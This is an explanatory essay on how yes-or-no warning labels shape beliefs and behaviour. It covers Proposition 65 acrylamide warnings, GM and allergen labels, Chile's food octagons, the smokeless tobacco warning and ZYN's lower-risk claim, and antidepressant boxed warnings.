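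The published level for acrylamide is 0.2 micrograms a day. In *California Chamber of Commerce v. Bonta*, a commentary on the 2025 case, food-law professor Fortin estimates that a single French fry contains roughly that much. The estimate assumes 50 micrograms per kilogram of fries, so a 100-gram portion would contain 5 micrograms, or 25 times the level. If the animal results carry over to people and risk rises in proportion to dose, eating that portion every day for life would add a cancer risk of about 1 in 4,000. If the results don't carry over, it might add nothing.

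In 2010 the Council for Education and Research on Toxics sued Starbucks, Peet's and others for selling coffee without warnings. The companies lost a first trial in 2014, and in 2018 a Los Angeles court ruled that coffee must carry warnings, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. OEHHA responded with a rule, *Exposures to Listed Chemicals in Coffee Posing No Significant Risk*, in which it declared that chemicals created by roasting the beans or brewing the coffee pose no significant cancer risk. The rule took effect in October 2019, and in 2022 a state appeal court upheld a judgment for the sellers, according to Justia's summary of *Council for Education and Research etc. v. Starbucks Corp*.

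The council had argued that coffee drinkers take in more acrylamide than the published level. The appeal judges replied that exceeding the level "does not imply it presents a significant risk of cancer", as quoted by Legal Newsline. The state had exempted coffee but not potato chips, so in 2020 a shopper could see a cancer warning on chips and none on coffee, and might reasonably have concluded that coffee contained no acrylamide.

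The California Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses that sell such foods, had sued in 2019 to end the warnings on food. The standard text at the time stated that acrylamide "is known to the State of California to cause cancer". In March 2022 a federal appeal court upheld a temporary ban on enforcing the warning requirement, objecting that "known" has a legal meaning that ordinary readers don't share, Courthouse News reported. Shoppers take the phrase to mean that acrylamide causes cancer in people, but under the statute, results in rats and mice can be enough for a chemical to count as "known" to cause cancer.

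The state tried twice to write a better warning. The second version, which took effect in 2023, called acrylamide "a probable human carcinogen" and added that many factors affect a person's risk, including how often and how much they eat. The third, in force from January 2025, attributed the finding to a named agency, for example "IARC has found acrylamide 'probably carcinogenic to humans'". California argued that every sentence of this version was true. On 2 May 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California agreed, but still held the warning misleading. The court considered the message as a whole, as the FTC had done with Kraft's cheese, and found that it would lead people to believe the food increased their own risk of cancer. The judge relied on the difference between hazard and risk, found no scientific consensus that acrylamide in food is a risk to people, and permanently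 barred the state from enforcing the requirement.

The ruling concerned compelled speech, in which the state had to show that its message was factual and uncontroversial. The judge decided this by reading the words in context, not by surveying shoppers. The ruling also depends on an open scientific question. An epidemiologist for the Chamber reviewed 62 studies of people's diets and found none showing that acrylamide in food raises cancer risk. Experts for the state replied that such studies can easily miss an effect, because cancer takes decades to develop and people's diets change. One of them, a former head of IARC's programme, saw links with ovarian, breast and endometrial cancer in recent work. If the state's experts are right, the message that acrylamide increases risk is true but doesn't tell shoppers by how much.

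California appealed on 2 June 2025, and the parties had mediation scheduled for February 2026, according to the National Law Review's *Your Proposition 65 2025 "Wrapped"* (2026). Courts have also rejected the warnings for glyphosate, a weedkiller, and for titanium dioxide in cosmetics.

### How large a risk do readers see?

The judges assumed that shoppers take the warning seriously. In the 1980s, the economist W. Kip Viscusi and two colleagues had begun testing how people respond to hazard warnings. *Informational Regulation of Consumer Health Risks* (Viscusi, Magat and Huber, 1986) reports a survey of almost 400 consumers, who took more or fewer precautions in line with the level of risk indicated and the amount of information about it. *Consumer Processing of Hazard Warning Information* (Magat, Viscusi and Huber, 1988) reports a later field experiment on 957 consumers, which used open-ended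 questions about what people remembered to learn how they store facts about a product's uses and risks.

The 1986 result is encouraging for warnings in general, but it depends on the warning indicating a level of risk, which Proposition 65 warnings don't do. In a 1988 article on food cancer warnings, quoted by the Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank, Viscusi feared that messages about very small risks would mainly alarm people and make them overreact. A shopper who reads "cause cancer" has to guess how large the risk is, and may base the guess on cigarettes, which carry the best-known cancer warning.

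Four studies published together in December 2025 tested the Proposition 65 warning itself. People who saw it rated both the product and the shop that sold it lower than people who didn't. How strongly they reacted varied with the kind of product and with where they lived. So people weren't simply ignoring the warning, and their lower opinion of the shop suggests they took it as evidence about the seller, much as readers in the last section guessed at the regulator's motive. But the ratings don't measure what chance of cancer shoppers had in mind. Someone who thinks the risk is 1 in 100,000 and someone who thinks it is 1 in 10 could both mark a product down a little.

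Viscusi later stressed the opposite danger. Robinson, Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2016), in *Efficient Warnings, Not “Wolf or Puppy” Warnings*, argue that official warnings describe large risks (wolves) and small ones (puppies) in the same words, so people learn to ignore both. They want warnings that let consumers roughly assess a risk, or at least tell a serious one from a mild one. In a passage Kirchner quotes, they conclude that Proposition 65 warnings "flunk the test of providing accurate or useful information to consumers."

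The same label can cause too much alarm or too little, depending on the person or the product. Shoppers who ignore a label are no better informed than they would be without it, but those who are strongly alarmed can end up worse informed, as described in the last section. The 2025 studies give more evidence that people react to labels than that they ignore them, though people who answer questions about a label in a study probably look at it harder than people in a shop.

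### The label's effect on sellers

A warning can also protect people who misread it or never see it, if it changes what companies sell. Craswell (2013), in *Static Versus Dynamic Disclosures*, distinguishes static disclosures, which help buyers choose among the products already on sale, from dynamic disclosures, which give sellers a reason to improve them. Craswell was replying to two law professors, Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, who had concluded that mandated disclosure regularly fails. He agrees with most of their criticism but objects that nobody can call a law a failure without first deciding what it was for.

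Proposition 65 works much better as a dynamic disclosure, meaning one that prompts companies to change their products. Researchers from the Silent Spring Institute and the University of California, Berkeley, interviewed 32 business leaders from about a dozen industries. Newser reports that 78% had reformulated products to avoid needing a warning, and 63% had also reformulated products sold outside California. The Silent Spring Institute's *Companies quietly switching out toxic product ingredients in response to California law* (2025) presents this as evidence that transparency laws can shift markets towards safer products. According to the Food Packaging Forum, 41% of those interviewed went further than the law required and removed listed chemicals altogether instead of reducing them to the permitted level, partly because they could not tell what that level meant for the amount in a product.

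Specific cases support the interviews. *Conducting evaluations of evidence that are transparent, timely* lists several from the state's website: manufacturers removed the solvent trichloroethylene from most correction fluids and toluene from most nail polishes, and cut the lead in ceramic glazes. The nail polish change helped salon workers, who handle the product all day and may never read the label.

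The Brockovich Report's *Labeling Chemicals Helps Lower Toxic Load* describes a study in *Environmental Health Perspectives* that used national survey data and found that levels of many listed chemicals in people's bodies had fallen across the United States. This is consistent with the interviews, but it is weaker evidence that the label was the cause, because a national decline could also reflect federal rules, lawsuits or changes in fashion. Steptoe argues that clean water, air and food laws deserve much of the credit. The interviews have a different weakness, since the 32 people who agreed to discuss their company's chemicals may not be typical.

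Companies can also replace a listed chemical with one that is no safer. When bisphenol A became a target of lawsuits, makers of receipt paper switched to the closely related bisphenol S. OEHHA later listed bisphenol S too, and according to the National Law Review, bisphenol S's share of the chemicals in violation notices rose from 14% to 34% between the second and third quarters of 2025. So for some years, a receipt without a warning could have been about as hazardous as one with a warning.

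A yes-or-no label gives companies the strongest incentive to improve products just over the threshold, which are often the least dangerous of those that carry it. The varnish maker who cuts a large risk tenfold still has to print the warning, and so gets no reward for preventing most of the cancers. A maker whose product is just over the threshold can lose the label by halving the risk. Overreaction may strengthen the incentive, because companies gain more by avoiding the label when shoppers exaggerate the danger. This exaggeration makes Proposition 65 warnings a poor guide for buyers, but it is probably also part of why the law has succeeded in changing what sellers do. Much of the rest of that success is due to lawsuits, so a warning without them might do less.

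### Genetically modified food

Opponents of mandatory labels on genetically modified (GM) food feared that the labels would convince people of a danger that didn't exist. Bar-Gill, Schkade and Sunstein's experiment gave some support to this fear, since some participants read a label as evidence of harm. Vermont's mandatory GM labelling law, the only such state law to take effect in the US, allowed a test outside the laboratory. It came into force in July 2016, shortly before a federal law replaced it.

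Kolodinsky and Lusk (2018), in *Mandatory Labels Can Improve Attitudes Toward Genetically Engineered Food*, compared surveys from Vermont and the rest of the country, taken before and after GM labels appeared in Vermont. They subtracted the change elsewhere from Vermont's to remove the effect of anything that had shifted opinion everywhere. Opposition to GM food fell in Vermont by 19% relative to the rest of the country. They suggest that a label gives people a sense of control, and people tend to fear a risk less when they feel able to avoid it. Familiarity could also explain the change, since a shopper who sees the label on a cereal she has eaten for years may decide that GM food can't be so bad.

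The fall in opposition counts against the simple prediction that a mandatory label will frighten people. But the survey measured attitudes, so it doesn't show that Vermonters estimated the danger any better, and the fall occurred in one small state whose legislature had chosen to label. Earlier experiments in Costanigro and Lusk's *The Signaling Effect of Mandatory Labels on Genetically Engineered Food* (2014) likewise found little evidence that seeing the labels made people more concerned.

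The experiments did show that wording affects choices. People would pay more to avoid food labelled as containing GM ingredients than to get food labelled as free of them. Either label sorts products into the same two groups, so a reader who drew every inference from the labels would treat them alike. A label can put someone off a product without making them more worried about GM food in general.

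### "May contain nuts"

For people with food allergies, the risk from a packaged food depends on how much of the allergen it contains and how sensitive they are. American law requires food companies to name major allergens used as ingredients, but it doesn't regulate warnings about traces that get in by accident, such as peanut dust from a shared production line. Companies add these warnings voluntarily, with no common threshold, and choose their own wording: "may contain peanuts", "made on shared equipment", "made in a facility that also processes peanuts".

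Shoppers treat different wordings of allergen warnings as different levels of risk. For *Food Allergen Labeling and Purchasing Habits in the United States and Canada* (2017), Marchisotto and colleagues surveyed 6,684 people who had food allergies or cared for someone who did. Only 11% bought foods with a "may contain" warning, but 40% bought foods labeled as made in a facility that also processes allergens. Nearly half did not know that these warnings are voluntary.

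Companies have no shared rule for choosing between the phrases, so the milder one doesn't guarantee a smaller amount. Hefle and colleagues (2007), in *Consumer Attitudes and Risks Associated with Packaged Foods Having Advisory Labeling Regarding the Presence of Peanuts*, tested products with various peanut warnings and found detectable peanut in about one in ten. They also found that the share of allergic consumers who heeded the warnings had fallen from 85% in 2003 to 75% in 2006. Readers expected the different phrases to mark different levels of risk, which they didn't. Proposition 65 has the reverse problem, since readers may not notice that one phrase covers a thousandfold range.

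Advisory allergen warnings still carry some information. *Food Allergen Advisory Labeling and Product Contamination with Egg, Milk, and Peanut* (Ford et al., 2010) found detectable allergen in 5.3% of foods with a warning and 1.9% of similar foods without one. A labelled product was nearly three times as likely to be contaminated, yet about 95% of labelled products had no detectable allergen. Someone who obeys every warning gives up many harmless foods. Someone who relies on the absence of a warning will be wrong about once in 50 products of this kind, and for a severely allergic child that could be more serious than a lifetime of unnecessary caution.

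Basing "may contain" labels on a threshold dose would make them more useful without adding any categories. An expert committee of the WHO and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization has recommended such doses, for instance 2 milligrams of peanut protein. If every company used them, the presence or absence of "may contain" would mean the same thing on every packet.

### One octagon or five letters

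Sugar, salt and saturated fat do more harm the more of them people eat, and governments have tried both coarse and finer labels for them. Since June 2016 Chile has required a black octagon with the words "high in" on packaged foods that exceed a limit for calories, sugar, saturated fat or sodium. Under the final sugar limit of 10 grams per 100 grams, a cereal with 11 grams of sugar carries the same octagon as a cereal with 40. In 2017 France adopted Nutri-Score, a voluntary five-letter scale from a dark green A to a dark orange E. Each food gets one letter, which weighs its calories, sugar, saturated fat and salt against its fibre, protein, fruit and vegetables.

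In tests, people rank foods more accurately with graded labels than with yes-or-no ones. Egnell and colleagues (2018), in *Objective Understanding of Front-of-Package Nutrition Labels*, asked about 12,000 adults in 12 countries to rank sets of three pizzas, three cakes and three breakfast cereals by nutritional quality, first without a label and then with one of five labels. Nutri-Score improved their answers most, followed by traffic lights for each nutrient, a star rating and a "high in" warning symbol. Some of the researchers had developed Nutri-Score, which is a reason for some caution. But the result is expected, because a yes-or-no label can't help anyone rank two foods that fall on the same side of the limit.

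The most detailed label, which gave each nutrient as a percentage of the recommended daily intake, helped least. Blackwell's theorem assumes that a person with the exact figures can work out the letter grade, but people in a shop, or even in an online survey, evidently don't.

Labels change what people buy much less than how they rank foods. In *Effects of Front-of-Pack Labels on the Nutritional Quality of Supermarket Food Purchases*, Dubois and colleagues (2021) tested four labels in a ten-week randomised trial in 60 French supermarkets, with stickers on more than 1,200 products. Nutri-Score raised purchases of foods in the best third of their category by 14% but did not reduce purchases of the worst. Averaged over the four labels, the effects on the nutritional quality of purchases were 17 times smaller than those in comparable laboratory studies.

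Yes-or-no warnings may be better than graded labels at turning people away from the least healthy products. *Impact of Color-Coded and Warning Nutrition Labelling Schemes* (Song and colleagues, 2021), a meta-analysis of experiments, found that warnings did more than colour-coded labels such as Nutri-Score to discourage unhealthy choices, but less to steer people towards healthier ones. In Chile, household purchases of drinks that carried an octagonal warning fell by about 24% in the first 18 months of the labelling law, according to *An Evaluation of Chile's Law of Food Labeling and Advertising on Sugar-Sweetened Beverage Purchases from 2015 to 2017* (Taillie and colleagues, 2020). The law also restricted advertising to children and banned the labelled products from schools, so the fall can't be attributed to the warning alone.

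Barahona, Otero and Otero (2023), in *Equilibrium Effects of Food Labeling Policies*, come closest to connecting Chile's purchases with beliefs. They combined sales records, mainly for breakfast cereals, with a survey of how healthy people thought each product was. Shoppers moved away from cereals with the octagon, mostly from those they had wrongly believed to be healthy. The octagon changed little when they already knew a cereal was full of sugar. People who understand a label should behave this way, because they should react only to new information.

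Many manufacturers also cut the sugar or calories in their cereals, and products bunched just below the legal limits, where a small recipe change was enough to remove the octagon. In the economists' model, the labels made consumers better off by an amount equal to 1.8% of total expenditure, and the companies' responses increased the gain. The benefit also depended on the thresholds the government chose. With the best thresholds, yes-or-no labels helped consumers about as much as a tax on sugar, and poorer households gained relatively more from the labels.

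## Why do most Americans think smokeless tobacco is as harmful as cigarettes?

Unlike Chile's octagon, one American tobacco warning compares products. Since 1986, federal law has required warnings on smokeless tobacco, which people chew or hold in the mouth instead of burning. One of them reads "This product is not a safe alternative to cigarettes." The warning is true, because smokeless tobacco can cause disease. Smokeless tobacco is much less harmful than cigarettes, but more than 90% of American adults think it is at least as harmful. Some readers take "not safe" to mean "not safer", which could explain the belief, but the evidence that the label caused it is weak.

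### A compromise in Congress

Kozlowski (2018), in *Origins in the USA in the 1980s of the warning*, traced the label's history through tobacco companies' internal documents and congressional hearing records. As late as 1979, the US Surgeon General had found no increase in deaths among Americans who used snuff or chewing tobacco. In 1981, a National Cancer Institute study of women in the southern states linked snuff to oral cancer. White nonsmokers who used it had about four times the usual risk, and long-term users had nearly 50 times the usual risk of gum and cheek cancer. Most of these women used dry snuff, which was less popular than moist snuff and probably more carcinogenic, but legislators never discussed the difference.

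In 1983, the United States Tobacco Company began promoting Skoal Bandits, small pouches of moist snuff, with the slogan "Take a pouch instead of a puff." The president of Lorillard, a cigarette company, complained that the campaign denigrated cigarettes. New York's attorney general objected that the slogan implied the pouches were safe, because cigarettes carried a health warning and the pouches didn't. The company agreed to drop the slogan, but it still had tote bags to give away at Yankee Stadium, so it put stickers on them denying that the slogan implied the pouches were safe.

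By January 1986, 26 states had passed laws requiring warnings, many of which mentioned nicotine or addiction. Manufacturers preferred a single set of federal warnings. The first federal bill, introduced in July 1985, proposed three: one about mouth cancer, one about gum disease and tooth loss, and one about nicotine and addiction. Neither the smokeless companies nor the cigarette companies wanted the addiction warning, which cigarette packs did not carry at the time. By October, negotiators were replacing it with "not a safe alternative". The addiction warning was added only later.

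Kozlowski found no evidence that anyone had tested how readers would understand the new wording. An anonymous reviewer of the paper, relying on a person involved in the talks, reported that a cigarette company had insisted on the wording. That is hearsay, but it fits Lorillard's complaint. Congressman Mike Synar told the House that the negotiators thought the warning necessary "given the widespread impression that smokeless tobacco use is safer than smoking," although that impression was correct.

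### How much less harmful?

In January 1986, a conference at the National Institutes of Health concluded that smokeless tobacco causes oral cancer and other mouth problems. It did not reach the same conclusion about cancers elsewhere in the body, and it had no direct data on heart disease. The evidence supported the claim that smokeless tobacco is not safe, but nobody had tried to show that it is as harmful as cigarettes.

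In a 2018 simulation, FDA scientists assumed that smokeless users have an 18% higher death rate than non-users. For smokers aged 55 to 64, they used increases of 179% for men and 135% for women. By these figures, smokeless tobacco adds about a tenth as much risk as smoking, though the comparison is rough because the 18% isn't specific to that age group. Some expert panels put the added risk at 5% or less of that from smoking. Smokeless tobacco is less harmful mainly because its users don't inhale smoke, which causes lung cancer and chronic lung disease. These estimates apply to North American and Scandinavian products. Borland, Cooper and colleagues (2011) point out in *Trends in beliefs about the harmfulness and use of stop-smoking medications* that some Asian and Sudanese products are very harmful.

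### Beliefs before and after the warning

At the hearings, a researcher told Congress about a survey of more than 5,000 high school students, published in 1985. She or he said that 77% of the students considered cigarettes harmful and only 40% considered smokeless tobacco harmful, and concluded that students saw smokeless tobacco as safe. But those percentages counted only the students who had answered "very harmful". Another 40% had called smokeless tobacco "somewhat harmful", 15% "slightly harmful" and only 3% "not harmful". Two-thirds said that it could cause cancer. At least 37% of the students must also have correctly rated smoking as the more harmful of the two, since 77% rated it "very harmful" and only 40% rated smokeless tobacco that way.

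In a national survey of adults from 2012–13, 9% thought that some smokeless products were less harmful than cigarettes, 74% disagreed and 17% didn't know (Kiviniemi and Kozlowski, 2015, *Deficiencies in public understanding about tobacco harm reduction*). *Perceived Harm of Snus and Smokeless Tobacco Among US Adults* (Persoskie, Portillo and colleagues, 2025) gives the latest national figures, from a survey that asked separately about snus, a Swedish type of moist snuff usually sold in pouches.

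| Belief compared with cigarettes, US adults, 2022–23 | Snus | Smokeless tobacco |
|---|---|---|
| Less harmful | 7.8% | 7.5% |
| About the same | 67.8% | 71.7% |
| More harmful | 23.5% | 20.0% |
| Don't know | 0.9% | 0.8% |

In 2018–19, the shares who answered "less harmful" were 6.4% for snus and 7.0% for smokeless tobacco, so beliefs have barely improved.

The two surveys aren't comparable, so they don't establish a fall from at least 37% to under 8%. One covered teenagers, who rated each product separately. The other covered adults, who compared the two products in a single question, and Kiviniemi and Kozlowski note that a direct comparison produces fewer "less harmful" answers. The share of people who don't know also seems to depend on the survey, since it was 17% in one and under 1% in the other. Some of the people who answered "about the same" may have had no real opinion, or may have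 meant only that both products are bad for you. Even people who answered correctly could be badly wrong about the size of the difference, because neither survey asked how much less harmful smokeless tobacco is.

### How readers take "not a safe alternative"

The best evidence that readers take the warning to mean "not safer" comes from interviews. Kozlowski describes a 2016 study in which several smokers thought the warning meant that smokeless tobacco was just as harmful as cigarettes, whatever people might believe. In a 2015 study, participants cited the warning to support their view that the two were equally harmful. These studies show that some people make this false inference, but a handful of interviews can't establish how common it is.

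A randomised experiment gave weaker support. Popova and Ling (2014), in *Nonsmokers’ responses to new warning labels on smokeless tobacco and electronic cigarettes*, showed advertisements to 483 American adults who did not use tobacco, and randomly assigned which warning label, if any, each person saw. Participants rated the harm of moist snuff, snus and e-cigarettes from 1 to 9 before and after seeing the advertisements. One label was the "not a safe alternative" warning. Another was a replacement that the tobacco company R. J. Reynolds proposed in 2011. It said that no tobacco product is safe but that "this product presents substantially lower risks to health than cigarettes". Each group had about 75 people.

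| What participants saw | Moist snuff | Snus | E-cigarettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Not a safe alternative" | 7.08 → 7.26 | 7.29 → 7.16 | 5.51 → 5.96* |
| "Substantially lower risks" | 7.47 → 6.96* | 7.13 → 6.89 | 4.81 → 5.15 |
| Tobacco advertisement, no label | 7.26 → 7.59 | 7.32 → 7.20 | 5.08 → 5.20 |
| Advertisement for another kind of product | 6.78 → 7.31 | 7.37 → 7.27 | 4.56 → 4.94 |

*Statistically significant change within the group

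The existing warning had no significant effect on harm ratings of moist snuff or snus, the products that carry it. Ratings of e-cigarettes rose by 0.45 points among people who saw the warning, but they also rose by 0.38 points among people who saw only advertisements for products such as phones or chewing gum, so the warning may have had little effect. Participants rated the harm of each product by itself, not in comparison with cigarettes, so the experiment didn't directly test whether people take "not safe" to mean "not safer than cigarettes." They also already thought snuff and snus were very harmful, which left little room for a warning to raise their ratings.

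Popova and Ling concluded that regulators should not allow the "lower risks" label, because it made people think moist snuff was less harmful. Whether that is a bad result depends on what we want a label to do. For someone who uses no tobacco, overestimating the harm of snuff matters little, since avoiding it is the right decision either way. But a smoker who can't give up nicotine and makes the same mistake will see no health reason to switch to snuff, and a snuff user who makes it will see no health reason to avoid cigarettes.

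### Other sources of the belief

Americans could have got the idea from many places besides the label. For *You might as well smoke* (2005), Phillips, Wang and Guenzel reviewed 316 websites that gave health information about smokeless tobacco in 2003. Of these, 108 described it as at least as bad as smoking, and only seven acknowledged it was less harmful. The American Cancer Society's site called the belief that it is safer "not true", and WHO's described it as "just as addictive and fatal as cigarettes". These statements were false, not merely coarse. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had answered "NO WAY!" to the question of whether smokeless tobacco was safer than cigarettes. After Kozlowski and a colleague protested, it replaced this with a literally true statement that the reviewers still considered misleading.

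Health professionals may also pass the belief on. In *U.S. healthcare provider risk perceptions of tobacco and nicotine-containing products*, a survey of 700 American clinicians, respondents rated the health risk of cigarettes at 96 out of 100 on average and that of smokeless tobacco at 76. That gap is much smaller than the research suggests.

People in other countries make similar mistakes. Lund and Vedoy (2019), in *Relative Risk Perceptions between Snus and Cigarettes in a Snus-Prevalent Society*, analysed surveys of 13,381 Norwegians between 2003 and 2018. On a scale from 1 to 7, respondents rated the harm of daily snus use at 5.14 on average and daily smoking at 6.48. Lund and Vedoy interpret this as a belief that snus is 79% as harmful as smoking, but the ratings can't be read as a ratio because the lowest point on the scale was "slightly harmful", not zero. Still, 40% of respondents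 gave snus a 6 or a 7, while expert committees put its risk below a tenth of that of smoking. Among South African smokers in 2007, only 5.7% thought snuff was less harmful than cigarettes, according to Ayo-Yusuf and Agaku (2014), in *Intention to Switch to Smokeless Tobacco Use among South African Smokers*. Warnings on American packs can't explain these results, although WHO recommended the same wording to other countries in 1988.

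Kozlowski suggests another explanation, that people tend to sort products into safe and unsafe and ignore the dose. This probably plays a part, but Americans don't treat all nicotine products alike. In the 2012–13 survey, 51% of those who had heard of e-cigarettes thought they were less harmful than cigarettes, compared with the 9% who thought so of smokeless tobacco. E-cigarettes had no federal warning at the time, which may explain the gap, but they were also new, most e-cigarette websites made health claims for them, and the survey worded the two questions differently.

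The best survey evidence for the label's critics comes from comparing countries. Borland and colleagues interviewed smokers in four countries between 2002 and 2009. Among smokers who had heard of smokeless tobacco, the odds of thinking that any of it was less harmful than cigarettes were about a third as high for Americans as for Britons, and about two-fifths as high for Canadians as for Britons. The United States and Canada both required the "not a safe alternative" warning. Britain and Australia banned smokeless tobacco, so smokers there wouldn't have seen a warning in shops. But British health authorities had also done more to teach smokers about nicotine, and four countries are too few to separate the effect of that teaching from the effect of the label.

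Another finding is evidence against the label being the cause. People who use smokeless tobacco see the warning more often than anyone else, yet in 2022–23 about 29% of them rated it less harmful than cigarettes, almost four times the share among all adults. They may have chosen it because they already believed this, so the figure doesn't rule out that the label misleads people. But most Americans never buy a tin, so the warning on it is unlikely to have misled them directly. The label more likely reinforced a belief that many people had picked up elsewhere, and made it harder to correct.

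### Nicotine warnings on e-cigarettes

American e-cigarettes now carry the kind of warning that tobacco companies avoided in 1986: "This product contains nicotine. Nicotine is an addictive chemical." *Warning Labels as a Public Health Intervention*, a review of research on warnings, explains that the government limited the warning to nicotine because the long-term harms of e-cigarettes are largely unknown. The warning is accurate and makes no comparison with cigarettes, so it avoids the worst problem with "not a safe alternative".

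Many Americans wrongly think that nicotine itself causes most smoking-related cancers, according to *Nicotine Risk Education and Its Impact on Knowledge, Perceptions, and Behavioral Intentions* (Imran, Patel and Snell, 2026). Someone who believes this might read the addiction warning on smokeless tobacco as a cancer warning, though it is unclear how many people do.

*The Role of e-Cigarette Packaging as a Health Communications Tool* describes focus groups in England and Scotland in which some people found a nicotine warning helpful, while some smokers thought it pointless because everyone already knew about nicotine. Participants assumed that any message on a pack was factual and required by the government. Several found messages about toxic chemicals the most believable because they thought e-cigarettes must contain something harmful. The trust that makes warnings effective would therefore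 also make people less likely to question a misleading one.

Putting the smokeless tobacco warning on e-cigarettes would probably mislead people in the same way. When researchers tried this in another focus group study, one participant concluded that "it's not a safer alternative to cigarettes, so why go to it". Many participants thought the warning was strong because it countered the general view that e-cigarettes are safer than cigarettes, a view Kiviniemi and Kozlowski considered correct.

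### Can a statement of lower risk correct the belief?

American companies may advertise a tobacco product as less harmful only if the FDA authorises the statement. The FDA's *Modified Risk Granted Orders* lists the products that have qualified, starting with eight kinds of General Snus in October 2019. A heated tobacco system called IQOS followed in 2020, VLN cigarettes in 2021 and Copenhagen Classic Snuff in 2023. On 30 June 2026, the FDA (2026) added 20 varieties of ZYN, a pouch that contains nicotine but no tobacco leaf. Its maker, Swedish Match, may now advertise that people who use ZYN in place of cigarettes have a "lower risk" of six diseases, among them lung cancer, mouth cancer, stroke and heart disease.

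The phrase "lower risk" in this statement is coarse too, because it gives the direction of the difference but not the size, which varies a lot by disease. The FDA's *Technical Project Lead (TPL) Review of MRTPAs* (2026) based its conclusions on decades of research on Swedish snus, because no long-term studies of nicotine pouches exist. In one study of construction workers who had never smoked, snus users had no more lung cancer than non-users, whereas smokers are about 25 times as likely to die of it as people who don't smoke. Snus users had a 27% higher risk of death from heart and artery disease than non-users, compared with two and a half to three times the risk for smokers.

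Swedish Match tested the ZYN statement by showing 3,450 adults an advertisement with or without it. Among smokers, 48% of those who saw the statement thought ZYN carried a lower risk of lung cancer than cigarettes, compared with 44% of those who didn't. The company didn't assign people to groups at random and reported no significance tests. If the two groups were about equal in size, a gap at least this large would appear in roughly one in five such studies even if the statement had no effect. The FDA took some reassurance from a 2025 experiment that tested the same wording on an unbranded pouch and found a statistically significant but modest improvement in beliefs.

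Switching lowers smokers' risk only if they give up cigarettes completely, and around a quarter of adults who use pouches also smoke. In an earlier study of the matching statement for General Snus, the company asked smokers how many cigarettes a day they could smoke while using snus and still lower their risk of disease. The statement raised the share who correctly answered "zero" from 45% to 56% among young adults and from 34% to 44% among older ones, so more than half of the older smokers still answered incorrectly.

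Some people also drew a false inference from the ZYN statement. Among smokers, 27% of those who saw it thought that ZYN carried a lower risk of lung cancer than approved stop-smoking treatments, compared with 23% of those who didn't see it, even though the statement compares ZYN only with cigarettes. Few people concluded that ZYN was harmless. When asked whether it was "risk free", 82% of smokers said no.

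Imran and colleagues reviewed 17 American experiments on messages about nicotine and the relative risks of different products. Nearly all of the messages improved people's knowledge or beliefs, but their effects on people's intentions were mixed. Most of the studies measured beliefs immediately afterwards, so we don't know how long the improvement lasts. Nationally, under 8% of adults still rated snus less harmful than cigarettes more than two years after the FDA first authorised the General Snus statement. But companies could use these statements only for particular products, so most people may never have seen one.

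### The worry about young people

Scientists generally agree that the ZYN statement is accurate, and critics worry mainly about its appeal to young people, according to Axios' *FDA allows ZYN to sell pouches on health benefits* (2026). The trade magazine Respiratory Therapy reported that the American Lung Association opposed the FDA's decision for this reason. Current use of nicotine pouches among high school students rose from 1.4% in 2022 to 2.3% in 2025, though it was stable from 2024 to 2025. Among middle and high school students who used pouches, 69% usually used ZYN.

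In Swedish Match's study, people aged 21 to 24 who had never regularly used tobacco were no more likely to say they would use ZYN if they saw the statement, but it lowered their rating of the risk of mouth cancer from 3.7 to 3.4 on a five-point scale. The FDA accepted that a lower sense of risk could later lead some young people to start. Direct evidence on teenagers is scarce, and only one of the 17 experiments Imran and colleagues reviewed tested them.

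Lund and Vedoy cite a model in which 14 to 25 people who had never smoked would have to take up snus to cancel the health gain from one new tobacco user who chose snus over cigarettes. The same number of ex-smokers would have to take up snus to cancel the gain from one smoker who switched to it. On these figures, accurate information would almost certainly improve public health if it persuaded many smokers to switch. But smokers who saw the ZYN statement were no more likely to say they would use the pouches or quit smoking. The FDA suggests that this may be because many participants already used pouches, and that repeated exposure might have a larger effect. If repeated exposure doesn't have a larger effect, smokers will gain little to offset any extra use by teenagers.

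The authorisation lasts five years, and the FDA can withdraw it if many more young people start using the pouches. The agency would struggle to tell how much of any increase the statement caused, though, because ZYN's maker also sponsors events and runs a rewards programme with expensive prizes.

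## What happens when a medicine carries a boxed warning or a list of side effects?

The strongest warning the FDA can require on a prescription drug is the boxed warning, often called a "black box", a short framed text at the top of the drug's prescribing information. The agency typically puts the same box on a whole class of drugs that work in a similar way, according to Scientific American's *FDA Strips Health Risk Warnings from Menopause Hormone Therapy*. The text inside may contain figures and conditions, but the box itself is a yes-or-no label.

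Doctors and pharmacists are the main readers, since the prescribing information is a long technical document written for them, but patients see the warning too. The Hospitalist reports that the FDA required the antidepressant box in television and print advertising as well as on the label. Ignite Healthwise (2026) says patients should also get a plain-language guide to the suicide risk with every prescription or refill. In *The FDA removes a long-standing warning from hormone-based menopause drugs* (Perrone, 2025), Steven Fleischman, president of the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists, complains that he can spend half an hour counselling a patient about hormone therapy, only for her to fill the prescription, see the warning and "just get scared".

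### The antidepressant warning for young people

In October 2003 the FDA warned that antidepressants might be linked to suicidal thoughts and behaviour in people under 18. A year later it announced a boxed warning, which took effect in January 2005. In May 2007 it extended the warning to adults up to age 24. Its advisers also wanted the box to mention that the risk did not appear to extend beyond young adults and that the drugs might protect elderly people, according to Pink Sheet's *FDA Should Add Age Modification To Antidepressant Suicidality Warning, Committee Says*.

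The evidence came from 24 short trials with more than 4,400 young patients. About 4% of those who took an antidepressant had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, compared with 2% of those who took a placebo, and nobody in the trials died by suicide. The FDA used these figures, which also appear in The Hospitalist. *Antidepressant Prescribing and Suicide/Self-Harm by Young Australians* (2020) gives the relative risk as 1.95, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.28 to 2.98, so the drugs may have raised the risk by as little as 28% or nearly tripled it. The best estimate is two extra cases per 100 patients. A 2007 meta-analysis led by Jeffrey Bridge, a suicide researcher, put the difference at about 0.7 percentage points, or one extra case per 140 patients or so.

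These figures are themselves coarse because they combine passing thoughts of suicide with actual attempts. Thoughts are a poor predictor of attempts, according to *What Do Patient-Level Studies Tell Us About Antidepressants and Suicide Risk?*, a review by Pies and George Dawson (2026). Most drug companies also exclude actively suicidal patients from their trials, so the participants were at lower risk than many of the people psychiatrists treat.

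The 2005 box included the 4% and 2% figures and mentioned that nobody had died, but the 2007 version left them out. Regulation (2026), the Cato Institute's magazine, prints the 2006, 2013 and 2024 boxes for the antidepressant Wellbutrin and explains that the FDA began to require shorter boxes under a general rule on labels. A short box is easier to read, but a doctor who reads nothing else learns that the risk rises but not by how much.

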